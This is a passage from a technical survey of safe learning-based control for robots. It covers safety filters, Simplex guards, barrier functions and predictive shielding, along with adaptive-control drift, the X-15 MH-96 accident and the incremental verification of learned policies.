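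The computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so going from the simulated pendulum's 50 measurements to the race car's 25,000 would multiply it by 125 million. Vignola and colleagues therefore use Gaussian processes only in simulation. On the car they use five neural networks, a version they call an empirical heuristic.

Their safety theorem covers only the Gaussian-process version, and it is expensive to satisfy. It requires enough randomly drawn models that at least one is close to the truth, and the number is about

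$$M \approx \ln(1/\delta)\; e^{\,d\,(B^2/2 + \phi)},$$

where $d$ is the number of state variables and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. With $B = 2$, $\phi = 3$ and $\delta = 0.01$, two state variables need about 100,000 models, and the car's seven need about $7 \times 10^{15}$. The simulations used 30, and the main ones also redrew the models' errors independently at every time step, a shortcut that the theorem does not cover. They stayed safe in nearly every test, which suggests that the theorem is far too pessimistic for these tasks, but the case for both simplifications rests on experience.

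A robot may also never find its best behaviour. Suppose the pendulum is safe only with gains from 0.3 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 1, and the best gain is 0.9. A learner that starts at 0.5 and accepts only settings that it can certify from their neighbours will never reach 0.9, because the gains between the two ranges are unsafe. Sui and colleagues prove that no other algorithm with the same assumptions and measurement accuracy could certify the upper range either. They therefore compare SafeOpt only with the best setting it can reach. Vignola and colleagues limit their optimality result in the same way, and note that a smaller safety margin can join regions that a larger one separates. An engineer who knows a safe setting in the upper range can also give it to the learner at the start.

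Wendl and colleagues get a stronger result, in which the learner's performance approaches that of the best safe policy overall. But they also need a stronger assumption about the cautious policy, that its expected future cost from every state is no higher than that of the best safe policy. If the cost is the number of falls, the pendulum would need a starting controller that is at least as good at preventing falls as the best safe policy, from every state the rod could be in.

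## Checking and correcting actions while the robot runs

The cautious policy that can take over from the race car's learner is an example of a more general design. Engineers can leave a learned policy unverified and put a small component, called a safety filter, between it and the motors. The filter checks every action while the robot runs and changes the unsafe ones. A proof then has to cover only the filter and a backup controller, which can both be simple. The policy can be a network of any size and can still be learning.

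### A guard and a backup controller

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) presents it as a way to combine the safety of a simple controller with the features of a sophisticated one. The Boeing 777's flight software also has a sophisticated controller for normal use and a backup controller, though neither learns.

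The switching rule depends on a recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup controller provably keeps the robot safe. Before a command goes to the motors, the guard computes every state the robot could reach before the next decision. If all of these states lie in the region, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over while it can still keep the robot safe.

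For the pendulum, the backup controller can brake with the full 5 N·m, and the earlier energy calculation gives the recoverable region. Suppose the rod is at 0.3 radians and moving outward at 0.6 radians per second, slightly below 0.69, the largest recoverable speed at that angle. If the learned policy commands no torque, gravity speeds the rod up to about 0.66 within 0.02 seconds, and by then the largest recoverable speed has dropped to 0.65. The guard therefore rejects the command. If the policy commands 1 N·m against the motion, the speed reaches only 0.64, and the guard accepts the command.

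According to *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), the sophisticated controller does not need to be verified or certified if the guard and backup controller are verified. The hard part is finding a recoverable region large enough to be useful. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives this region from a barrier function for the backup controller. A computer finds the function by either optimising polynomials or training a network. The design belongs to the Neural Simplex family, in which the policy can also retrain during use.

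### A filter made from a barrier function

A barrier function can also tell the filter how far to correct an action. Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a wall at $p = 1$, and its action $u$ is a speed between −1 and 1:

$$p' = p + 0.1u.$$

Take $h = 1 - p$, the distance to the wall, and let it fall by at most 20% per step. Then

$$1 - p - 0.1u \ge 0.8\,(1 - p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad u \le 2(1 - p).$$

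At $p = 0.9$, the filter cuts the proposed speed from 1.0 to 0.2. If a disturbance can push the robot towards the wall by up to 0.01 in each step, the rule becomes $u \le 2(1-p) - 0.1$, and the filter cuts the speed to 0.1.

This protection makes the robot slower. Without disturbances, the filter doesn't change the actions of a robot moving at full speed until $p = 0.5$. From there, an unfiltered robot would reach the wall in five steps, while the filtered one takes 18 steps to get within 0.01 of the wall.

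A robot with several motors has many permitted actions, and the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, finding it is usually a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

### Replacing, projecting or masking

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, searched 620 papers and found 47 whose methods give hard safety guarantees both during and after learning. They sort these methods by what the filter does to an action. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it. At $p = 0.9$, it might replace a proposed speed of 1.0 with a stop, if the backup controller stops the robot, or with a random speed between −1 and 0.2. Projection picks the nearest safe action, which is 0.2 in this example. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the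 policy chooses.

Masking is easy when the list of actions is finite. The filter tests each action, deletes the unsafe ones and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three speeds, and only the first is unsafe, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4.

When actions are continuous, the filter cannot check them one by one, so it must compute the whole set of safe actions and adjust the policy's output to fall within it. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that, for continuous systems in general, finding the filter that permits every safe action is undecidable. Practical methods permit only some of the safe actions.

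Krasowski and colleagues propose what they believe is the first masking method for continuous actions. It shrinks the full range of actions into a box with the same centre. At $p = 0.9$ the safe speeds run from −1 to 0.2, but the largest safe box with that centre runs only from −0.2 to 0.2. The mask correctly reduces a proposed speed of 1.0 to 0.2, but it also slows a safe full-speed retreat from −1 to −0.2.

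The correction method affects what the learner explores. If the learner at $p = 0.9$ draws speeds evenly between −1 and 1, projection turns 40% of them into exactly 0.2. The robot then keeps moving towards the wall, and after one such step its limit falls to 0.16. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row likewise left projection with very few safe actions. Random replacement spreads the corrected actions over the whole safe range.

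### The methods compared

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on two simulated tasks. Their pendulum has the same weight and length as the one in the running example, but its motor limit is 30 instead of 5. Their quadrotor flies in a vertical plane, with six state variables, two actions and small random disturbances. They linearised its equations around hovering. For each task they computed an invariant set in advance. A filter accepted an action only if every state it could lead to at the next step lay inside that set.

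The experiments used four standard learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and PPO), with PPO in discrete and continuous versions. Each combination of algorithm and filter was trained ten times, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

The filtered learners had no safety violations, while the unfiltered learners had some even after training converged. The filtered learners also scored better early in training and converged about as fast or faster, probably because they had fewer actions to explore. Averaged over the five learners, replacement gave the highest reward on the quadrotor and changed the fewest actions.

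The table gives results for trained quadrotor policies over 30 test episodes. Rewards closer to zero are better. "Replacement" means a random safe action.

| Learner | Violation rate, no filter | Reward, no filter | Reward, replacement | Actions replaced | Reward, projection | Actions projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.39 | 23% | −0.31 | 47% |
| PPO, discrete | 0 | −0.11 | −0.13 | 2% | −0.34 | 46% |
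| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.19 | 12% | −0.25 | 26% |
| SAC | 0.96 | −0.88 | −0.15 | 5% | −0.20 | 52% |

Discrete PPO did well without a filter once trained. The other three learners in the table produced useful policies only with the filter. Masking did better than both methods in the table when used with TD3 (−0.16), but worse than both with continuous PPO (−0.43).

Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement, mainly because it is simple and performed well, but they want tests on harder tasks. They argue their results should carry over to real robots because engineers often verify a complex machine through a simple model with an added disturbance. That argument supports the safety result better than it supports the ranking of methods, which already changes from one learning algorithm to another.

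### Planning a way back to safety

Barrier functions are hard to find for machines with many joints. A predictive filter instead searches, before each action, for a short plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The plan must respect all limits and end in a known safe set. If the filter finds such a plan, the robot takes the first action. If the search fails at the next step, the robot continues with the previous plan, which still ends in the safe set.

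A related method, model predictive shielding, simulates a fixed backup policy instead of searching. The robot takes the proposed action only if the backup policy would reach the safe set from the next state. Nobody has to prove in advance that the backup policy works, because the filter checks it at every step. However, long simulations can be too slow.

Both methods need an invariant safe set. The simplest choice is the set of states at rest, but then every plan must end with the robot stopped, which slows the robot down. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to learn a larger set for a robot arm. For each position and direction of movement, the network predicts the highest speed from which the arm can still stop in time.

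A learned set is seldom exactly invariant. When Lunardi and colleagues sampled 100,000 states near the edge of one, 0.91% failed the test for invariance. They therefore proved that weaker conditions are enough for some predictive controllers, which let the arm leave the set temporarily if it can return within the planning horizon. Only 0.02% of the states failed the weakest condition. This is still not a proof, so they added a fallback. When the controller stops finding plans that renew its guarantee, it computes a path to a standstill from a predicted state inside the set. The fallback assumes that the arm can stop from every state in the learned set and that the computer finds the path in time.

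They compared the controllers on 400 simulated reaching tasks with four moving joints. A controller that planned 15 steps ahead, with no condition on where the plan ended, failed in almost 70% of them. With plans of 45 steps and a wide safety margin, their most reliable controller failed in fewer than 2%, with a cost 15% to 18% above the best possible. Requiring every plan to end at rest prevented all failures but raised the cost to over 30% above the best possible. For an arm beside a person, that slower controller may well be the better choice.

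So far Lunardi and colleagues have used the planner to control the arm directly. They list filtering a learned policy as future work.

### Rules from a logical proof

A filter can also use a rule whose safety is proved once, for all states. Fulton and Platzer did this in 2018 with justified speculative control. They describe the motion in a logic for differential equations and use a theorem prover to show that any controller following the rule stays safe. The learner then chooses only among the actions the rule permits.

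A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows what such a rule looks like. Let $v$ be its speed, $A$ its acceleration, $B$ its braking and $T$ the time between decisions. The car may accelerate only if it could still stop afterwards:

$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B} \le \text{gap}.$$

At 20 metres per second, with $A = 2$, $B = 5$ and $T = 0.1$, the gap must be at least 42.8 metres. The formula holds for every speed and every gap, without a grid or a time limit.

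A second check compares each observed movement with the model. If the two do not match, the proof no longer applies, and the learner may also try actions that the rule forbids. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the learner can use its distance from the modelled states to find its way back to them, which makes unsafe behaviour less likely but does not rule it out.

Comparing the observed motion with the model cannot reveal a fault until it affects the motion. If a wet road halves the car's braking but not its acceleration, the motion matches the model until the car brakes, and by then it needs 83.6 metres to stop instead of 42.8. In 2019 Fulton and Platzer extended the method to several candidate models. Krasowski and colleagues note that the guarantee then requires at least one of the models to be correct at all times.

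### Filters built on a learned model

If no trusted model is available, the filter can learn one. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) fits a model to the robot's data and approximates it near the current state with a linear model and an error bound. The method then works backwards from the safety requirement to the conditions that the next few actions must meet. This filter checks more than one step ahead, unlike the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues.

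In their example a car must keep its speed $v$ at or below 1. Its speed changes by $0.1a$ per step, where $a$ is the acceleration, plus an error of at most 0.01. Starting from 0.9 and looking two steps ahead, the worst errors give

$$0.91 + 0.1a_0 \le 1, \qquad 0.92 + 0.1a_0 + 0.1a_1 \le 1.$$

If the car cannot brake, $a_1$ is at least zero, and the filter reduces the proposed acceleration from 1 to 0.8. The filter allows a car that can brake to accelerate at 0.9, because the car can slow down in the next step.

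If the learned model has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its error bound at each step, the probability that the robot is still safe after five steps is at least 99.5%. The theorem covers only steps within the planning horizon, and the linear approximation is accurate only near the current state, so the horizon has to be short. The first policy runs without a filter because no model exists yet.

On ten simulated tasks, Anderson and colleagues report 89% fewer violations than constrained policy optimisation and 73% fewer than a filter that uses a neural network to predict danger. Almost all of the gain over the neural filter came from two tasks, where violations fell from 2,389 to 6 and from 124 to 2. On the six other tasks where violations occurred, the average reduction was only about 8%, and the neural filter did better on three of them. On the pendulum task, 1,211 violations remained. The method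 is suitable for a simulator or a sturdy robot, but not for a robot that could hurt someone.

Anderson and colleagues attribute the worse results partly to the crude linear model and partly to the horizon, which is too short to include dangers further ahead. They suggest starting with a conservative model from an engineer, which would also protect the first policy.

### Robot arms and drones

Stopping is an easy backup action for a robot arm. Lunardi and colleagues describe systems for shared workspaces that stop the arm along its planned path when a person comes too close. A person can still walk into a stationary arm, so designers often aim for a weaker goal that does not count unavoidable collisions caused by someone else as violations.

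Lunardi and colleagues also tested one of their controllers on a real six-joint arm. The arm followed a box held by a person who deliberately led it towards obstacles, and it never hit one or exceeded a joint limit. This is good evidence that the method runs on hardware, but weak evidence that it protects people, because the hard constraints covered the fixed obstacles but not the person. The 15 cm gap between arm and box was only a target in the controller's objective. Because of friction in the joints, the controller also planned from its own predictions instead of the arm's measured position.

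Evidence for learned policies on robot arms is also limited. Of the 47 methods that Krasowski and colleagues reviewed, three concern arms, compared with eleven for aerial vehicles. Two of the three arm methods include physical experiments.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Potok, 2018) applies the easier, finite kind of filtering to a continuous machine, a fire-fighting drone. A learned planner chooses where the drone should go next, and a conventional controller flies it there. For each choice, the filter computes the reachable set of a drone model with nine state variables and blocks the choice if the drone might hit an obstacle. The drone moves the same way wherever it starts, so the filter can shift an earlier result to a new position instead of computing it again. The policies avoided every unsafe state in Potok's test scenarios, all of which were simulated.

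### How filters fail

A filter can run out of safe actions. Suppose the robot near the wall cannot reverse. With disturbances of up to 0.01 per step, the rule $u \le 2(1-p) - 0.1$ requires a negative speed beyond $p = 0.95$, so the robot has no permitted action. This is a design error, because the barrier function does not account for the motor's limits. Krasowski and colleagues accept an action only if every state it could lead to has another safe action. If the robot starts in a state with a safe action, it will then always have one. Even so, small numerical errors sometimes left their projection method without a solution. In that case, they recommend reusing the previous solution or switching to a backup controller.

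Filters can also be too cautious. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stays safe by never leaving the side of the road. They advise designers to match the set of verified actions as closely as possible to the set of safe ones, and they describe methods that learn tighter disturbance bounds from data. Tighter bounds let the robot do more, but they can be too small, as can a Lipschitz constant estimated from data.

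The filter can prevent a collision even when the robot's model is wrong. If the robot near the wall moves twice as fast as its model predicts, its distance from the wall falls by 40% per step instead of 20%, and it never hits the wall. It would avoid the wall at up to five times the predicted speed. But if the position sensor reads 0.02 too low, the robot creeps forward until the reading approaches 1, and by then it has hit the wall.

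Krasowski and colleagues accept that the perception system needs verification too, at least to show that its errors stay within known bounds. The filter can then subtract the largest possible error from the distance. They also recommend checking that the model's predictions, including the disturbance, cover all the behaviour recorded from the real machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) add an uncertainty monitor to Simplex, so that a robust backup controller can take over when the monitor detects trouble, as well as when the robot nears the edge of its recoverable region.

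The filter must also finish its calculations before the next action is due. On the real arm, Lunardi and colleagues allowed 10 milliseconds per step, and the whole cycle met this limit only 92% of the time. They expect a compiled program to be much faster than their Python one. A backup controller that only has to supply one safe action is quicker than a search, which favours replacement. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, object that existing designs for backup controllers set no deadline for bringing the robot back on course.

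Finally, a policy can become reliant on its filter. In the quadrotor tests with continuous PPO, how much it did so depended on what the learner recorded after the filter replaced an action. When the learner recorded the safe action as its own, the trained policy needed correction in 86% of steps. Recording actions this way violates PPO's assumption that its data come from its own policy. When the learner recorded its original proposal and lost some reward for every correction, the figure fell to 10%, and the policy also performed better. Krasowski and colleagues recommend this penalty but warn that a learner may exploit it. With discrete PPO and the same penalty, the filter corrected almost no actions, but the proof still covers that policy only while the filter is in place.

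## Controllers that go on learning after they are verified

A policy behind a verified filter can change freely, but without a filter the proof applies to the policy itself, and a small update can invalidate it. With the control law $u = -k_1\theta - k_2\omega$, the pendulum settles near upright only if $k_1$ exceeds 9.81. A proof for $k_1 = 10$ is correct, but if learning then lowers the gain by 2%, to 9.8, the proof no longer applies and the rod falls.

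A proof about a controller that keeps learning also has to cover the changes between parameter values, even if each value has been proved safe separately. With $k_2 = 0.5$, the rod settles if $k_1$ stays at 20 or stays at 30. But if the learner keeps switching $k_1$, so that it is 30 while the rod moves towards upright and 20 while it moves away, each swing goes about 14% further than the one before, because the strong pull gives the rod more speed than the weak pull can remove.

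### One proof for every future gain

Adaptive control has such proofs for simple systems, though it did not start with them. In 1958, Whitaker and colleagues published an early update rule that became known as the MIT rule. It moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the squared tracking error fastest. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, engineers soon realised that the rule can cause instability, especially when the adjustment lags behind the measured error. Researchers then began to choose a Lyapunov function first and derive the update rule from it.

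The simplest case is a robot with one state,

$$\dot x = ax + u,$$

where the designer does not know the constant $a$. The robot should follow a reference model, an imaginary system that settles at the command $r$:

$$\dot m = -cm + cr.$$

The controller and its update rule are

$$u = -kx + cr, \qquad \dot k = g\,e\,x, \qquad e = x - m.$$

With the ideal gain $k^* = a + c$, the robot would obey the same equation as the model. The controller never uses $k^*$, which depends on the unknown $a$, but the proof does. Subtracting the model from the robot gives $\dot e = -ce - (k-k^*)x$. The Lyapunov function combines the tracking error with the gain error:

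$$V = \frac{e^2}{2} + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2g}.$$

Its rate of change is

$$\dot V = -ce^2 - (k-k^*)\,ex + (k-k^*)\,ex = -ce^2.$$

The update rule makes the two terms with the unknown $k^*$ cancel, so $V$ never rises. Suppose the tracking error $e$ starts at zero, the initial gain error is at most 2, and $g = 100$. Then $V$ starts at no more than $4/200 = 0.02$, so $e^2/2$ never exceeds 0.02 and the tracking error never exceeds 0.2.

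This one proof covers every value the gain will take, including a bad initial one. With $c = 1$ and a gain that starts 2 too low, the initial controller gives $\dot x = x + r$, which would be unstable if the gain stayed fixed, but adaptation keeps the error within 0.2. If the command is bounded, the error also tends to zero.

The proof does not show that the gain reaches $k^*$. Suppose $c = 1$, the command is zero, and the robot rests at zero with a gain 1.5 too low. After a tiny push, $x$ grows to about 0.05 before the rising gain brings it back to zero. The gain then stops 0.5 below $k^*$, because the controller learns nothing more from a robot at rest (its movements are not persistently exciting).

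### When the equation has the wrong form

The derivation assumes that the robot has one state, that the action takes effect at once, and that nothing pushes the robot. Add a constant push $d = 0.1$ and keep the command at zero. The update rule becomes $\dot k = gx^2$, which is never negative, so the gain can only rise. The robot settles near $x = d/(k-a)$, and the gain follows

$$(k-a)^3 \approx 3\,g\,d^2\,t.$$

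A high gain does no harm in the equation as written, but a computer that acts every 0.02 seconds overcorrects once $k - a$ exceeds about 100, and the robot then oscillates more and more widely. With $g = 100$, the gain takes almost four days to reach that point. By then $x$ has shrunk to 0.001, so an operator who watched only the tracking error would see steady improvement until shortly before the failure. Raising $g$ to 10,000 tightens the original error bound from 0.2 to 0.02, but the failure then occurs in less than an hour.

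Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, found this weakness in a wide class of published algorithms. The algorithms' stability proofs assumed that the designer knows the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of lags between command and response. Real machines have extra lags at high frequencies. In the paper's main simulations, the designer models the plant's one slow lag but leaves out a pair of heavily damped lags about 15 times faster.

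| Command | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | None | Unstable |
| $0.3 + 2\sin 8t$ | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | Unstable |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | Gain drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Output settles for a long time, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second the plant's response lags by half a cycle, so each correction arrives after the error has reversed and makes the error larger. The last two runs fail through drift. With constant commands, Rohrs and colleagues saw drift for sinusoidal disturbances at every frequency they tried, and they conclude that even a tiny disturbance eventually causes instability if it persists. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output. The same relation holds in the one-state example, so halving its push would delay the failure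 from four days to about fifteen.

In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) wrote that instability could result "with high probability". In the 1985 version, they limited their conclusion to the algorithms as published and called instability likely.

In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström explains the drift differently. A constant command carries enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller adjusts two, so the pair can drift along a line of values that fit equally well. A slow and sufficiently large sinusoidal command would determine both. Rohrs and colleagues agree that such commands can help, but warn that they are not a complete remedy. The two explanations are compatible, and both leave a problem for a robot that must hold still. For such cases, Åström suggests adding a test signal or switching the adaptation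 off.

### The X-15 accident

An adaptive controller contributed to a fatal crash of the X-15, an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive flight control system called the MH-96. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the loss of that aircraft the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

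NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 controller chose its gains. These set how strongly the control surfaces responded to errors in the aircraft's rotation. The controller raised each gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a set size. Designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. The system flew 65 times, reaching a maximum altitude of 108 km, and pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere.

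The X-15's adaptive controller set its gain according to the size of an oscillation, which is an imperfect measure of how close a system is to instability. Slack in the mechanical linkages hid small oscillations, so the gain could stay at its maximum during re-entry, when the thickening air made the control surfaces more powerful. Electrical noise drove the gain too low. Large pilot commands could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, which let the gain rise past the stable limit. NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

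On 15 November 1967, a minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what followed. The aircraft drifted off its heading, and about four minutes after launch the pilot, Michael Adams, reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft began to break up.

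Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from these oscillations, which they think Adams would probably have prevented by disengaging the MH-96. They also blame factors other than the controller. Nobody had required environmental tests of the experimental equipment, ground control kept reassuring Adams despite clear signs of malfunction, and one cockpit instrument had two easily confused modes. They conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it in time.

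The MH-96 had no stability proof, so the accident is not evidence against the Lyapunov-based designs that came later. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tested one of those designs in a simulated X-15, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The reconstructed MH-96 lost control, while the new controller completed the manoeuvre. The new controller calculates how much of the tracking error comes from control surfaces at their limits and does not adapt to that part.

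The simulation by Dydek and colleagues is not enough to support their claim that every X-15 flight would have been safe with today's controllers. They chose the 80% loss of effectiveness themselves, and their proof assumes a loss of exactly this kind. The simulation also did not reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin, and it leaves out the misleading instrument and the ground controllers.

### Repairs and what they cost

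Control engineers responded to drift by changing the update rule. In the one-state example with $c = 1$ and pushes of up to 0.1, $V$ changes at a rate of at most $-e^2 + 0.1|e|$. $V$ can therefore rise only while the tracking error $e$ is smaller than 0.1 in magnitude, and an error that small may come entirely from the push.

A dead zone stops the update whenever the error is below a set level, here 0.1. With a constant push of 0.1 and a zero command, the gain then rises no further than $k^*$. The designer has to know how large the pushes can be, and the controller stops improving once the error is within 0.1, even if the pushes later disappear.

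Leakage pulls the gain steadily back towards zero or towards a prior guess:

$$\dot k = g\,e\,x - 0.1\,k.$$

If $a = 1$, the constant push now raises the gain to about 2.9, where it stops, and the designer needs no bound on the push. But the leak continues even without a push. The gain then sinks until it can barely hold the robot, and $x$ settles about 0.03 away from zero instead of returning to it. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* compares modified update rules of this kind to regularisation in machine learning, which also discourages extreme parameter values.

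Projection keeps the gain inside a range fixed in advance. If the range contains $k^*$, stopping at its edge leaves the gain closer to $k^*$ than the original rule would, so the Lyapunov argument still works. If every gain in the range is within 2 of $k^*$, then $V$ never exceeds $0.005 + 0.02 = 0.025$, and the tracking error stays below 0.23 despite the pushes. Choosing the range requires prior knowledge, because the range has to include $k^*$ and exclude gains high enough to excite the lags that the designer left out.

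*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) calculates suitable ranges for one-state plants. It proves that projection keeps the whole system bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics, and demonstrates the result on the example of Rohrs and colleagues. This answers their objection for that class. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, notes that finding useful numerical stability margins remained an open problem long after the theory of the early 1980s. Its solution covers a class of linear plants whose states the controller can measure.

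### Options for a reinforcement learner

A policy network has thousands of weights, and its designer usually has no equation showing that some ideal set of weights would make the robot copy a reference model. Without such an equation, the designer cannot use the cancellation that proved the one-state case. The table lists what a designer can do instead, with classical adaptation in the last row.

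| Approach | What may change | Guarantee that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Verify again after each update | Any parameter, once the new proof is ready | The original guarantee, for each version that passes |
| Keep updates inside a proved set | Parameters within the set | Whatever the proof shows for the whole set |
| Put a verified guard around the policy | Everything in the policy | The robot stays safe, but may not reach its goal |
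| Adapt a few parameters of a known equation | Those parameters, at any time | A bound on tracking error, if the equation has the right form |

Verification is still too slow to repeat after every update. The fastest reachability proof for the twelve-state quadrotor took 33 seconds, in which a learner updating 50 times a second would change 1,650 times, and a Lyapunov certificate for the cart and pole took 21 hours. Repeated verification therefore suits learners that update between runs or once a day. A new policy verified from a set of starting states can take over only in one of those states, while one with a Lyapunov certificate can take over anywhere inside its certified region.

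Most updates are small, so much of the old proof may still be useful. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts the new branch-and-bound proof from the old tree of splits, adjusted according to which splits helped. If the old proof ended with 1,000 pieces of the problem after repeated splitting in two, it also examined 999 larger ones. Starting with the final pieces saves about half the work, and removing useless splits can save more. The verifier checks every piece again with the new weights, so an outdated tree slows verification but cannot make the proof wrong.

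*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) instead has the verifier record combinations of splits it has ruled out, so that later searches can skip them. Reusing these records is riskier after the network is updated, because a combination ruled out under the old weights may be possible under the new ones. It is safest when the network stays the same and only the verification query changes.

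### Limiting the updates in advance

A single proof can also cover a whole set of parameters. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with an interval and computes the reachable set for all weights in those intervals. The result holds as long as the weights stay within their intervals. In the earlier example $x' = x + 0.1u$, let the network compute $u = -wx$ with $w$ anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Each step multiplies the state by a number between 0.85 and 0.95, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there, even if $w$ changes at every step. Wider intervals allow more learning but also enlarge the computed set, and the proof fails if that set becomes too large.

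The pendulum shows what this approach can achieve and what it costs. The Lyapunov function found earlier for gains of 20 and 6 also falls at every step, near upright, for all four corners of the box

$$15 \le k_1 \le 25, \qquad 4 \le k_2 \le 8.$$

The new value of $V$ is a convex function of the gains, so $V$ falls for every pair inside the box as well. A learner can therefore change both gains at every step, as long as it clips each one to its range. The growing swings described earlier cannot occur, because they require a damping gain of 0.5, far outside the box. However, the strongest gains reach the motor's limit sooner, so the certified ellipse shrinks from $V \le 2.15$ to $V \le 1.28$ and loses about 40% of its area.

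*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to policy networks. It collects safe demonstrations on a first task, computes the largest region it can certify around the weights of a safe policy, and then lets any gradient-based learner train on a new task. After each update, it clips the weights back into the region, as projection does in adaptive control. The certificate covers the robot's safety on the first task even after these updates, but not its safety on the new task.

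*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) uses similar regions for machine learning models in general. It guarantees a limit on the expected value of a measure such as prediction error, which for a robot would be as weak as a limit on expected cost.

### Retraining behind a fixed guard

*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, lets a policy network retrain while the machine is in use. The guard and the backup controller work as in other Simplex designs and never change, so their proof holds for every version of the network.

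While the backup is in control, the network keeps proposing actions, but the robot does not carry them out. A simulator predicts the outcome of each proposal, and the learning algorithm penalises those that the guard would reject. The network regains control when that is safe, for example when a simulation shows that the guard would not need to intervene for the next several steps.

In the main experiment, a simulated rover drives to a target among 12 obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to brake. The guard adds a safety distance and an allowance for gaps between the rover's sensors, so it requires 0.41 metres of free space at that speed. The guard intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, and these interventions led to about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested successive versions of the network without the guard, each from the same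 1,000 starting states.

| Retraining updates | Runs in which the guard would have intervened | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Retraining made the network safer and more successful, although more runs timed out at first. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrated on situations that the rover met. But the final network would still have needed the guard in 8 of 1,000 runs.

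Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. Its backup controller can only switch the pump off. Nothing can remove insulin already in the body, so the guard must act before blood sugar falls too low. The researchers started with a deliberately undertrained network, and the guard intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test from 1,000 starting states, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did.

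The data recorded when an action is rejected during training strongly affects the policy the network learns. Phan and colleagues compared two methods on a simulated pendulum. When the learner recorded the backup's action in place of its own, the finished policy proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. The finished policy never proposed one when the learner had instead recorded its own action with a large penalty and ended the run safely. Krasowski and colleagues found a similar but less extreme effect in their quadrotor tests.

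All these experiments took place in simulation, where the guard had a reliable model and complete state information. A real rover might brake less well than its model predicts, like the car on a wet road. Updating the guard's model from data would address that problem, but the guard would then be a learning component too, and its proof would no longer apply after each update.

### Adapting a few known quantities

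If the designer trusts the form of the robot's equations, the learner can adjust only the unknown constants. The one-state proof extends to rigid robot arms because unknown masses enter their equations linearly, as $a$ does in the example. An arm that picks up a load can then adapt to the extra weight without pausing for verification.

The bound on the error during adaptation may still be too large to be useful. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) reports flight tests from Learn-to-Fly, a programme in which an aircraft updates a model of its own dynamics in flight. In one test, engineers used the flaps to remove the aircraft's natural stability in roll. The tracking errors were large at first, but the system quickly learned the new dynamics and the oscillations died down for a time. A pilot who flew the same aircraft by remote control found it difficult to handle.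 The test shows that adaptation can cope with a severe change, though an aircraft close to the ground might crash in the first few seconds, before the errors shrink.

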